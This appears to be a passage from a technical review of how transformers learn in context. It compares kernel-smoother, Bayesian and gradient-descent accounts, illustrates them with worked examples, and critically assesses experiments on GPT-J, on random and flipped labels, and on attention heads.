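Collins and colleagues also found that the steepness of the functions mattered more than their shape. Heads trained on straight-line functions did well on cosine functions with the same maximum slope. Heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or ten times flatter did much worse on the same test, even though their training functions were closer in form to the test functions. This is as expected of a smoother whose bandwidth is fixed after training, since a single head of this kind can't widen its average when the function in a new prompt is flatter.

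Training can also change which differences between inputs count. In another experiment, the inputs had ten dimensions, but the labels depended on only two directions. The softmax head learned to measure similarity only along those two, while linear attention learned no useful structure. A textbook smoother wouldn't pick out the two directions either. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that the classical smoother measures only the distance between inputs, whereas attention uses the labels to learn its measure of similarity.

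As the kernel narrows, the weighted average approaches the label of the closest demonstration. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that gradient descent can train a softmax attention layer to follow this nearest-neighbour rule. In their setup, the inputs lie on a sphere, so a larger dot product always means a shorter distance. The demonstrations' labels can be random, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer for the query is defined as the label of its nearest neighbour. The layer approaches the rule as the scale of its attention scores grows without limit.

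The proof assumes that the value matrix is fixed and that training starts with every query-key weight at zero except one, which suppresses the query's own token. Under those conditions the training error goes to zero. The trained layer also stays close to the nearest-neighbour rule on other distributions over the sphere, if the labels are bounded and the query is rarely almost the same distance from demonstrations with different labels.

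This theorem is stronger than a construction because training provably reaches the behaviour, and it includes an out-of-distribution guarantee. But Li and colleagues used nearest-neighbour answers as the training targets, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model would learn this rule for other tasks. With noisy labels from a smooth function, a wider average is usually better than the nearest neighbour alone.

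### Why averaging cannot continue a line

A single attention head that averages the raw labels 2 and 4 can't output 6. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces this limit to the denominator in softmax attention, so no choice of query and key matrices can remove it.

The problem starts while the query is still within the range of the demonstrated inputs. Suppose the prompt demonstrates the doubling rule at the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the smoother is exactly right at 3, because the errors from the two sides cancel. At 5, all the other demonstrations lie to the left and have smaller labels, so the prediction is about 9.0 instead of 10.

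Statisticians call this boundary bias, and Zuo and colleagues argue that it is likely to be common in models that predict the next item in a sequence. The standard remedy is local linear regression, which fits a line around the query, with more weight on nearby points, instead of averaging their labels. It chooses an intercept $b$ and a slope $W$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \kappa(q_*, k_i)\,\lVert v_i - b - W(k_i - q_*)\rVert^2$$

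and predicts $b$. With the two original demonstrations, the fitted line passes through both points and gives 6 at the query 3. The weights on the labels are −1 and 2, which no smoother could produce.

Zuo and colleagues built an attention layer on this principle. They proved that, for functions steep enough at the edge of the data, the smoother's squared error with $n$ examples shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even with the best bandwidth, while the error of local linear regression shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. They also compared the smoother with fitting a straight line to all the data. If the true function is curved, the smoother's error goes to zero as examples are added, while the straight line's error does not. Averaging therefore works well for irregular curves when there are many examples, though it is a poor way to continue a line.

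A deeper transformer can get around the limit, for instance if its later layers average the remaining errors instead of the raw labels. It then resembles gradient descent more than a single smoother.

### A model with the smoother built in

Han and colleagues claim that pretrained language models come to behave like kernel smoothers without being designed to. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, instead built a smoother into the architecture. They started from TabICL, a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones without further training. They replaced its last stage, a multilayer perceptron, with an explicit weighted average of the labels in the table, and fine-tuned the model on synthetic data. They call the result KernelICL.

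These are the mean accuracies on 55 binary classification datasets:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TabICL, ensemble of 32 variants | 83.33 |
| TabICL, single model | 83.05 |
| TabICL, fine-tuned like KernelICL, with a multilayer perceptron | 82.91 |
| KernelICL, dot-product kernel | 82.88 |
| KernelICL, Gaussian kernel | 82.87 |
| KernelICL, nearest neighbours | 82.79 |

The fairest comparison is with the model in the third row, which had the same fine-tuning. Building in the kernel smoother reduced performance by between 0.03 and 0.12 percentage points, and the differences between KernelICL and the TabICL models were not statistically significant.

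Restricting predictions to averages of the labels is unlikely to hurt much in this setting. With labels of 0 and 1, an average is a probability, and a sensible prediction has to lie between 0 and 1 anyway. So the result doesn't show that a built-in smoother would do as little harm in regression, where a model may have to predict values outside the range of labels it has seen.

The transformer also does most of its computation before the averaging. Miftachov and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour predictions whose weights were similarly concentrated, and found that those using the transformer's internal vectors were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those using the raw inputs. Describing the last step as a smoother doesn't explain how the earlier layers learned which rows to treat as similar.

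The averages are easy to inspect in principle, but the Gaussian kernel spread the weights about as widely as an equal average over 29% of the table. Using just five neighbours made each prediction much easier to check but reduced accuracy to 81.28%.

### What an R² of 0.9992 measures

Arda and colleagues report that a kernel description explains 99.92% of the variation in two models' predictions ($R^2 = 0.9992$). One model was a single layer of linear attention, and the other was a single-layer state-space model, which compresses the past into a fixed-size running state instead of keeping every token. Both predicted labels generated by a noisy linear function of two inputs. For each architecture, they trained five models and chose the one with the lowest validation error.

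"Kernel" has yet another meaning in this study. It refers to weights that depend on how long ago an example appeared, and not on how similar its input is to the query. With 501 examples in the sequence, the fitted formula is

$$\hat{y}_* = x_*^\top \sum_{u=0}^{500} A_u\, x_{501-u}\, y_{501-u}$$

where each $A_u$ is a two-by-two matrix for examples $u$ steps back from the latest one. This isn't a smoother, because the weights on the labels can be negative and needn't sum to one.

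Arda and colleagues fitted the matrices to the models' own predictions on 8,192 sequences and measured $R^2$ on 2,048 new ones. The result supports the first claim in the table, a functional match on familiar inputs. It is a fairly weak version of that claim, because the researchers estimated the formula's roughly 2,000 coefficients from the model it describes. They had also proved that neither architecture can do better than weights of this kind, which depend only on elapsed time, so a close fit is not very surprising. A more demanding test is their theory's prediction that the weights would be equal within a fixed window for linear attention and decay exponentially for the state-space model. The fitted weights differed from the predicted ones by 13.5% and 15.6% respectively.

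The same study fitted weights over time to one-layer softmax transformers and to Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model. In one task, the models had to track a slowly drifting number from noisy readings. A weighted sum of past readings described both architectures' predictions well, with an average $R^2$ of at least 0.96, but the transformer's fitted weights were 68% away from the best ones, which are those of the Bayesian forecast.

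## The claim that language models do kernel regression

Attention and kernel smoothers share a formula. In 2023, Han and colleagues made the further claim that a language model pretrained on ordinary text labels a query by averaging the demonstrations' labels, weighting each label in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. They supported this with a theorem about Bayesian inference and experiments on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters.

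The paper's wording has since become more cautious. The 2023 abstract proposed that language models "can simulate kernel regression with internal representations". The 2025 journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues), proposes only a "perspective" on how the models behave.

### Text as a mixture of hidden Markov models

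The theorem is about an idealised corpus generated by a hidden Markov model, which produces text from a chain of states that the reader never sees. At each step, the current state emits a random token and the model moves at random to the next state. Han and colleagues assume that each task has its own hidden Markov model and merge these into one large model, in which each task has a distinct start state. A prompt is a series of demonstrations of one task, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break.

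They take two assumptions from Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory of in-context learning. The delimiter assumption is that after a delimiter the model always jumps to the start state of some task, so that each demonstration begins afresh. The distinguishability assumption is that the text of any two tasks differs enough for a reader to tell them apart:

$$\epsilon_{KL} > \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon_r \epsilon_d}$$

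Here $\epsilon_{KL}$ is the least evidence that a demonstration provides, on average, for the right task over a wrong one. The other two quantities are the lowest probability of emitting a delimiter and the lowest probability of moving to any particular start state. If these are 1% and 0.1%, a typical demonstration has to favour the right task by a factor of more than 100,000. This requirement is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as the number of tasks grows, because each start state gets a smaller share of the probability.

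To compare two inputs, Han and colleagues summarise each as a matrix $T_x$. Suppose there are only two hidden states, A and B. State A emits the word "good" with probability 0.6 and state B with probability 0.1, and either state has a 90% chance of persisting to the next step. Then

$$T_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & 0.06 \\ 0.01 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry is the probability that the model, starting in A, emits "good" and moves to B. For a longer text, $T_x$ is the product of the matrices for its tokens. The kernel is

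$$\mathcal{K}(x, x') = \mathrm{vec}(T_x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{vec}(T_{x'})$$

where vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long list, and $\Sigma$ records how those entries vary together across the pretraining text. Roughly speaking, two inputs are similar if they have the same implications for what comes next.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem compares the posterior predictive for this idealised corpus with a weighted average of the labels:

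$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i \mathcal{K}(x_{\text{test}}, x_i)\, e(y_i)}{\sum_j \mathcal{K}(x_{\text{test}}, x_j)}$$

Each $e(y_i)$ is a list with a 1 for the demonstrated label and a 0 for every other token, so $\hat{y}$ is meant to be a list of probabilities. With $n$ demonstrations, a vocabulary of $m$ tokens and probability at least $1 - \delta$, the two forecasts differ on any token by no more than about

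$$\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} \ln \tfrac{4m}{\delta}}$$

The argument relies on the fact that, if $\Sigma$ comes from the task's own text, averaging $\mathcal{K}(x_{\text{test}}, x_i)\,\mathrm{vec}(T_{x_i})$ over many demonstrations gives back $\mathrm{vec}(T_{x_{\text{test}}})$. The same weights therefore recover the query's value of any quantity that depends linearly on $T_x$, and Han and colleagues treat the label probabilities as such a quantity. The square root comes from chance variation among the demonstrations. Because the tasks are distinguishable, a Bayesian forecaster has almost certainly identified the task by the end of a long prompt, so the forecast for that task is close to the full posterior predictive.

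The term $\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta$ appears because the kernel uses $\Sigma$ from the whole pretraining corpus in place of the task's own. The factor $\epsilon_\theta$ measures the difference between their inverses, and $\eta$ is an upper limit on the size of $T_x$. Neither depends on $n$, so more demonstrations don't reduce this error, and the abstract's claim of convergence holds only if the term is close to zero. The assumptions also conflict somewhat, because tasks must be different enough to tell apart, yet the text of each one must resemble the corpus as a whole.

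Even the shrinking term is large for prompts of ordinary length. With 16 demonstrations, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 95% confidence, it is about 0.97, which is almost useless as a bound on an error in a probability. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,500 demonstrations.

### A gap between the theorem and its proof

The theorem divides the weighted sum of labels by the sum of the kernel scores, as a smoother does, but the proof in the appendix of the 2023 version divides by $n$. The small numerical data set shows how much this difference can matter. If we use the input itself in place of $\mathrm{vec}(T_x)$, then $\Sigma$ is the average squared input, $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$. At the query 3, the labels 2 and 4 then have scores of 1.2 and 2.4.

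| Formula | Calculation | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the number of demonstrations, as in the proof | (1.2 × 2 + 2.4 × 4) / 2 | 6 |
| Divide by the sum of the scores, as in the theorem | (1.2 × 2 + 2.4 × 4) / 3.6 | 3.3 |

The proof's formula gives the least-squares answer because least squares also multiplies the labels by $\Sigma^{-1}$ and the inputs, though it estimates $\Sigma$ from the demonstrations. So the proof supports something closer to linear regression on features of the text than to a kernel smoother. The proof's formula agrees with a kernel smoother on long prompts if the scores average one, but the theorem doesn't assume this and the proof doesn't show it.

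The scores can also be negative. Suppose three equally common texts have the summaries (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). No entry is negative, but the kernel score between the first and third texts is −0.5, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ contains negative numbers. A formula with negative weights can produce "probabilities" below zero, and a single softmax head can't reproduce such a formula exactly because its weights are always positive.

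Neither side of the theorem involves a transformer. Han and colleagues connect the theorem to transformers through what they call a "loose analogy", in which value vectors correspond to labels, query and key vectors to $\mathrm{vec}(T_x)$, and attention scores to the kernel. They also argue that calculating the Bayesian forecast directly would take a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the prompt, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A kernel average needs only one attention layer once earlier layers have summarized each input. This makes the kernel formula reasonable to look for, but other methods also fit into a fixed number of layers.

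### What the GPT-J experiments measured

Han and colleagues began with SST-2, a data set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Apart from the start of the prompt and the last few tokens of the query, GPT-J's attention was concentrated on the demonstrations' label tokens, as one would expect if the model averages labels.

They then tried to reproduce the model's answers from attention alone. For each head, they took the highest attention weight within each demonstration, used these weights to average the labels, and chose the label with the larger total. The best head, in the 17th of 28 layers, agreed with GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time and with the correct answer 86.4% of the time.

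A later table gives the best head's agreement with GPT-J on each of six tasks, from 62.8% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, to 86.4% on SST-2. The text describes the 86.4% as agreement with the correct answers, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. With a single head for all the tasks, agreement ranges from 62.2% to 81.7%.

These figures come from the best of 448 heads, but selection alone doesn't explain them. If all 448 guessed at random, the best would agree with the model on only about 65 of 100 reviews. Still, agreement is a weak test when there are just two labels and the model and the head are both usually right. Han and colleagues report that GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 is 89.6%. If the model's and the head's errors were independent, the two would still agree about 79% of the time.

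The head could also match GPT-J's answer without producing it. By layer 17, GPT-J may already have classified the query as a positive review, and a head might then attend to positive demonstrations. Some of the paper's other results fit this reading. Attention in the most accurate heads tended to favour demonstrations after which GPT-J would make similar predictions, although the correlation was modest. Simple probes could also read those predictions from the key vectors and the labels from the value vectors, though this doesn't show that GPT-J uses that information. Han and colleagues didn't remove the head or change its output to see whether GPT-J's answer changed.

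The results on MNLI are harder to reconcile with the claim. GPT-J scored 38.3%, little better than guessing among three options, while averaging labels with the best head's attention scored 97.4%. The model and that head can agree on at most 40.9% of the items, which is the 38.3% that the model gets right plus the 2.6% that the head gets wrong. So the head that scored 97.4% can't be the one with 62.8% agreement if both figures refer to the same items. A procedure that is right so much more often than the model is not how the model produces its answers, though Han and colleagues present the high score as evidence that the kernel is valid.

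Miftachov and colleagues describe this kernel structure as emerging implicitly, whereas they built the average into KernelICL. The idea that GPT-J computes such an average is a hypothesis about a much larger computation.

### What the kernel account gets right

The account explains several things that prompt designers had already noticed. Demonstrations that resemble the query help more than random ones, and choosing them is like narrowing a smoother's bandwidth. It also explains why changing the label words hurts performance. If the output is a vote among the demonstrated labels, replacing "positive" and "negative" with unrelated words moves the answer to those words. If the demonstrations come from an unusual distribution, $\epsilon_\theta$ may be larger and the prediction worse.

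Other accounts can explain some of this too, since similar examples help most methods that learn from examples. Han and colleagues also say that their account does not explain why models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, or why they often do well when the labels are random.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues had reported the random-label result a year earlier, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They gave language models 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's options. They tested six models, including GPT-J, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. (The "12 models" in the abstract are these six, each counted twice, once per scoring method.) Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

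A weighted vote over the labels can't behave like this. With two options and labels chosen by coin flips, it is right half the time, whatever the weights. A model that keeps most of its accuracy must get the correct relation between inputs and labels from somewhere other than the prompt.

Min and colleagues found that other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the usual scoring method, in which the model predicts the label from the input. The drop was at most 2 points with the reverse method, which scores the input given each possible label.

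The finding has limits. On many of the classification data sets, GPT-J and two other models weren't significantly better than guessing under the usual scoring method even with correct labels, so random labels couldn't lower their accuracy much. In some cases, labels that were always wrong also lowered performance more than random ones did. They lowered GPT-J's classification performance by nearly 10 points, though it was still better than with no demonstrations.

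### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated two abilities that ordinary prompts mix together. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the prompt and applying what the model learned about it in pretraining. It needs the inputs and the set of labels but not the pairing between them. Task learning means learning a new mapping from the input-label pairs.

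Pan and colleagues measured recognition by using random labels. They measured learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigning them for every prompt and removing any description of the task. They ran both tests on 16 data sets with GPT-3 and two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for models with 350 million parameters, but it hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones.

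A kernel smoother can only do task learning, because every label it uses has to come from a pair in the prompt, although pretraining may determine which inputs count as similar. The kernel account therefore leaves out task recognition, which small models mainly rely on. It is more plausible for large models given unfamiliar labels, but Pan and colleagues caution that a model might map those labels back to concepts it learned in pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

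Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Flipped labels

Systematically wrong labels are a better test than random ones because they contradict what the model learned in training. If every good review in the prompt is labeled negative and every bad one positive, a weighted vote with unchanged weights reverses all its answers, so an accuracy of 90% would fall to 10%.

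In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues tried this with 16 demonstrations per class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the prompt. Small models largely ignored the flipped labels, and even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions tuned to follow instructions never dropped significantly below chance. Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues conclude that it strengthens both the ability to learn labels from the prompt and the use of prior knowledge, but the use of prior knowledge more.

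More recent open models also partly follow the prompt and partly rely on their prior knowledge. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. The table compares one of them with text-davinci-002. The last column shows what a weighted vote would score with flipped labels if it matched the model's accuracy with correct labels.

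| Model and task | Correct labels (%) | Flipped labels (%) | Weighted vote, flipped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, average of six tasks | 90.3 | 22.5 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SST-2 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IMDB film reviews | 93.7 | 48.4 | 6.3 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts with a few examples can't override the meaning of label words in models of this size. Part of the evidence is the "semantic override rate", which counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those two always differ, so the rate is zero for any model and can't support the conclusion. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion, because one flipped demonstration lowered Llama's accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. The prompt's influence was still growing when the experiment stopped.

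Results from longer prompts suggest that this continues. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a language model that adopts flipped labels for financial news, although it needs many more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona. But longer prompts may not fully remove the effect of prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that, at the longest prompts tested, LLaMA and Falcon models usually still performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with default ones.

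*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that state-space models, which have no attention heads, also learn flipped labels on tasks that involve understanding a passage. Their learning curves have the same general shape as those of attention models, though attention models gained the most from extra demonstrations. Since a model can learn a reversed mapping from its prompt without a softmax average over the labels, learning flipped labels is poor evidence that a transformer uses one.

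### Which heads choose the label

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, ran the kind of intervention that the GPT-J study lacks. They gave every attention head in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models of up to 34 billion parameters two scores. The recognition score is high if the head's output points strongly towards the demonstrated labels as a group, and the learning score is high if the output favours the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score.

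Removing the recognition heads from Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. When the learning heads were removed instead, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%. Recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while learning heads attended mainly to the query.

This changes how we should interpret the attention to label tokens that Han and colleagues observed. In the simplest kernel account, the heads that attend to the labels weight them by similarity, and this weighting determines the answer. In Yang and colleagues' models, those heads mainly establish the possible answers. The models could still do kernel smoothing less directly, for instance if earlier layers had already moved label information into the query's tokens.

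The "learning heads" seem to use the mapping shown in the demonstrations. Knowledge from pretraining could also lead a head to favour the correct label, but disabling these heads still hurt performance about as much when Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues also saved the recognition heads' outputs from prompts with demonstrations and inserted their sum into prompts without any. This raised accuracy to about the level that demonstrations normally give. The inserted vector was the same for every query, so most of the benefit of demonstrations on these classification tasks didn't depend on comparing the query with each demonstration, which is how kernel regression works.

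## Linear attention as one step of gradient descent

Unlike a kernel smoother, linear attention can predict 6 when the labels are 2 and 4, because its attention weights need not sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues found parameters for which one layer of linear attention changes the query's prediction exactly as one step of gradient descent would.

Suppose a linear model predicts each label as $Wx_i$, and its error on the $n$ demonstrations is

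$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ from the starting coefficients $W_0$ changes them by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

A gradient descent step adds up each demonstration's current error multiplied by its input. A linear attention layer also adds up one product per demonstration, so it can compute the same update.

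### The construction

Each demonstration is a single token $(x_i, y_i)$. The query token is $(x_*, -W_0x_*)$, which holds the starting prediction with its sign reversed. The weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I$$

where $P$ is the matrix that multiplies the head's output before it joins the residual stream. The layer then works as follows:

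1. The key matrix keeps only the input, so each key is $(x_i, 0)$. The query vector is $(x_*, 0)$, and the attention score is the dot product $x_i^\top x_*$.
2. The value matrix computes the starting model's error on each demonstration, which gives the value vector $(0,\ W_0x_i - y_i)$.
3. The head multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and scales the sum by $\eta/n$. The output is $\left(0,\ \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_*\right)$, which equals $(0,\ -\Delta W x_*)$.
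4. The residual stream adds this to the query token, which becomes $(x_*,\ -(W_0 + \Delta W)x_*)$. Reversing the sign of the second entry gives the prediction after one gradient step.

The same layer also updates the demonstrations, replacing each label $y_j$ with $y_j - \Delta W x_j$, the part that the step has not yet explained. Changing the labels while keeping $W_0$ fixed is equivalent to updating the weights to $W_0 + \Delta W$, because the error on each demonstration is the same either way.

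For the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, let the starting slope be zero and $\eta/n$ be 0.1, which is the same as a step size of 0.1 on half the total squared error. At the query 3, the scores are 3 and 6, so the first layer predicts $0.1\,(2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6) = 3$. Gradient descent's first slope is $0.1\,(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = 1$, which also gives 3. Further layers with the same weights continue the descent:

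| | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Query token | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

The predictions approach 6, the least-squares answer, as the remaining labels shrink to zero.

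In the first layer, the query's own token doesn't affect the prediction because its label entry is zero. From the second layer on, the head has to exclude that token. Otherwise the entry −3 would count as a label, and the second prediction would be 1.8 instead of 4.5.

An interchange intervention can test whether this network represents the slope, even though no single number in it holds the slope. Changing the slope from 1 to 3 after the first layer requires overwriting the label residuals with −1 and −2 and the query's entry with −9. The next layer then predicts 7.5, which corresponds to a slope of 2.5, the same slope that gradient descent gives.

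The construction depends on the input format. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate input and label tokens, the first layer seemed to copy each input and its label into one token. The network matched one gradient step instead of two, took about ten times as long to train, and needed softmax attention in the first layer. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) traces the dependence on format to the fact that linear attention always multiplies three matrices derived from the input. Adding constant matrices to the keys, queries and values removes this restriction and allows gradient descent for ridge regression with a more natural format. The original construction also needs weight matrices that are mostly zeros, which a pretrained language model may not have.

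### What a trained layer does

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless linear problems with ten input variables and ten demonstrations per prompt. They compared it with one gradient step from zero, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks. The two methods made nearly identical predictions on new tasks, and those predictions changed in nearly the same way when the query changed slightly.

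The trained weights also matched the constructed ones. Doubling $PW_V$ while halving $W_K^\top W_Q$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the researchers first corrected for this arbitrary scale. They then averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same error as either original. For a network this small, this means the trained layer uses the same algorithm as the constructed one, in addition to making the same predictions.

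The trained layer and the gradient step also both became much less accurate when the inputs were larger than in training. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, which the layer had not been trained for. With each update reduced to 75% of its size, both steadily lowered the error for 50 steps. The match depended on varied training data. A layer trained on 128 fixed tasks did not align with gradient descent, while one trained on 8,192 aligned almost perfectly.

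### The best possible single layer

Three theoretical papers explain this result. They are by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*; Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*; and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. All three study one head of linear attention without multilayer perceptrons, with each input and label joined in one token. The training error is the squared error at the query, averaged over infinitely many prompts. Inputs and true coefficients are independent and normal with mean zero. The other assumptions differ:

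| Result | Covariance of the inputs | Covariance of the true coefficients | Label noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Identity | Identity | Normal, variance σ² | Every set of weights with the lowest error takes one plain gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any fixed Σ | Identity | None | One set of weights with the lowest error takes one preconditioned step |
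| Zhang and colleagues | Any fixed Λ | Identity | None | Training reaches such weights from a suitable start |

Mahankali and colleagues show that the training error equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective coefficients and those of ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer here, so training pushes the layer towards it. But ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix built from the demonstrations, and a single linear layer can only multiply and add. The closest it can get is

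$$\hat{y}_* = \eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i^\top x_*$$

with one best value of $\eta$. (Here $\eta$ is a step size on half the total squared error, so it takes the place of $\eta/n$ above.) Under these assumptions no direction in the input space is special, so one number is enough. For $d$ input variables, the paper's formula for the best step size simplifies to $\eta = 1/(n + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$.

This step size suits the average prompt but may not suit a particular one. With one input variable, two demonstrations and negligible noise, the step size is 1/4. Given the prompt "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", the layer then outputs 7.5 instead of 6. It overshoots because the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than two typical draws from a standard normal distribution.

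Even the best single layer can predict poorly. Without noise, its average squared error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ times the error of always predicting zero, where $d$ is the number of variables and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With 20 variables and 40 demonstrations, the ratio is 34%, while least squares makes no error.

**Preconditioning.** If some inputs vary more than others, a plain gradient step gives them too much influence. On long prompts, it multiplies each true coefficient by the variance of its input (when the inputs are uncorrelated). A preconditioned step corrects this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $A$, which allows a different step size in each direction. Ahn and colleagues found that the best choice is

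$$A = \left[\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I\right]^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt, $\Lambda$ is the inputs' covariance and $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances. For long training prompts, $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$. For short ones, the last term acts like a ridge penalty. If two inputs have variances of 4 and 1 and $N$ is 10, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63, a ratio of 3 instead of 4.

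**Nonlinear targets.** Changing the labels matters less than changing the inputs. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best layer still takes one step of gradient descent on linear regression when the target is, for example, a random neural network with normally distributed weights. A linear attention layer can compute little else. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) studies labels that are a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs, and concludes that linear attention can learn only the linear part of that function. If the label is the square of the sum and the inputs are standard normal, the linear part is zero, so the layer can learn nothing about the weights from the demonstrations.

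### Convergence

The training error is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could get stuck before it reaches the best ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does reach them. At the start, the combined value and projection matrix is zero except for the entry that passes on the label. The combined key and query matrix uses only the inputs and has no negative eigenvalues. Both start at the same scale $s$, which must be small enough that $s^2\,\lVert A^{-1}\rVert\sqrt{d} < 2$.

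From there, training converges to weights that give the prediction

$$\hat{y}_* = x_*^\top A\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i y_i\right)$$

on a new prompt with $n$ demonstrations. When $\Lambda$ is the identity, these are von Oswald and colleagues' weights with a particular step size, up to the arbitrary scale. So for this one-layer network, the theorem establishes the procedure as well as the outputs. Zhang and colleagues leave convergence from other starting points open.

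The trained layer's predictions depend on the length of its training prompts. With training prompts of length $N$ and a test prompt of length $n$, its error relative to the best linear predictor is at most of order $1/n + 1/N^2$, so a longer test prompt shrinks only the first term. With 20-dimensional standard normal inputs and training prompts of 40 demonstrations, $A$ is the identity divided by 1.525, so even on an infinitely long prompt the layer's prediction is only about 66% of the correct value.

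### When the inputs change

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to work out which changes after training do little harm to the layer's predictions. If the prompts are long enough, these include new coefficients, noisy labels, queries drawn from a different distribution than the demonstrations, and even nonlinear targets.

Changing the demonstrations' inputs is more damaging. If all the inputs are $c$ times as large as in training, the sum $\frac{1}{n}\sum x_i x_i^\top$ grows by a factor of $c^2$ but $A$ stays fixed, so the prediction is about $c^2$ times the right answer. Doubling the inputs makes the prediction about four times too large, whereas least squares would not be affected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer does not run least squares, even though its predictions look similar on familiar prompts.

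Training on varied data doesn't solve the problem for a single linear attention layer. Zhang and colleagues considered prompts in which each input variable has its own variance, drawn anew for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Training still converges to the best available weights, but with long prompts the trained layer multiplies each true coefficient by a third of its input's variance. The resulting coefficients are all correct only if every variance is 3, and on average they are a third of their true values.

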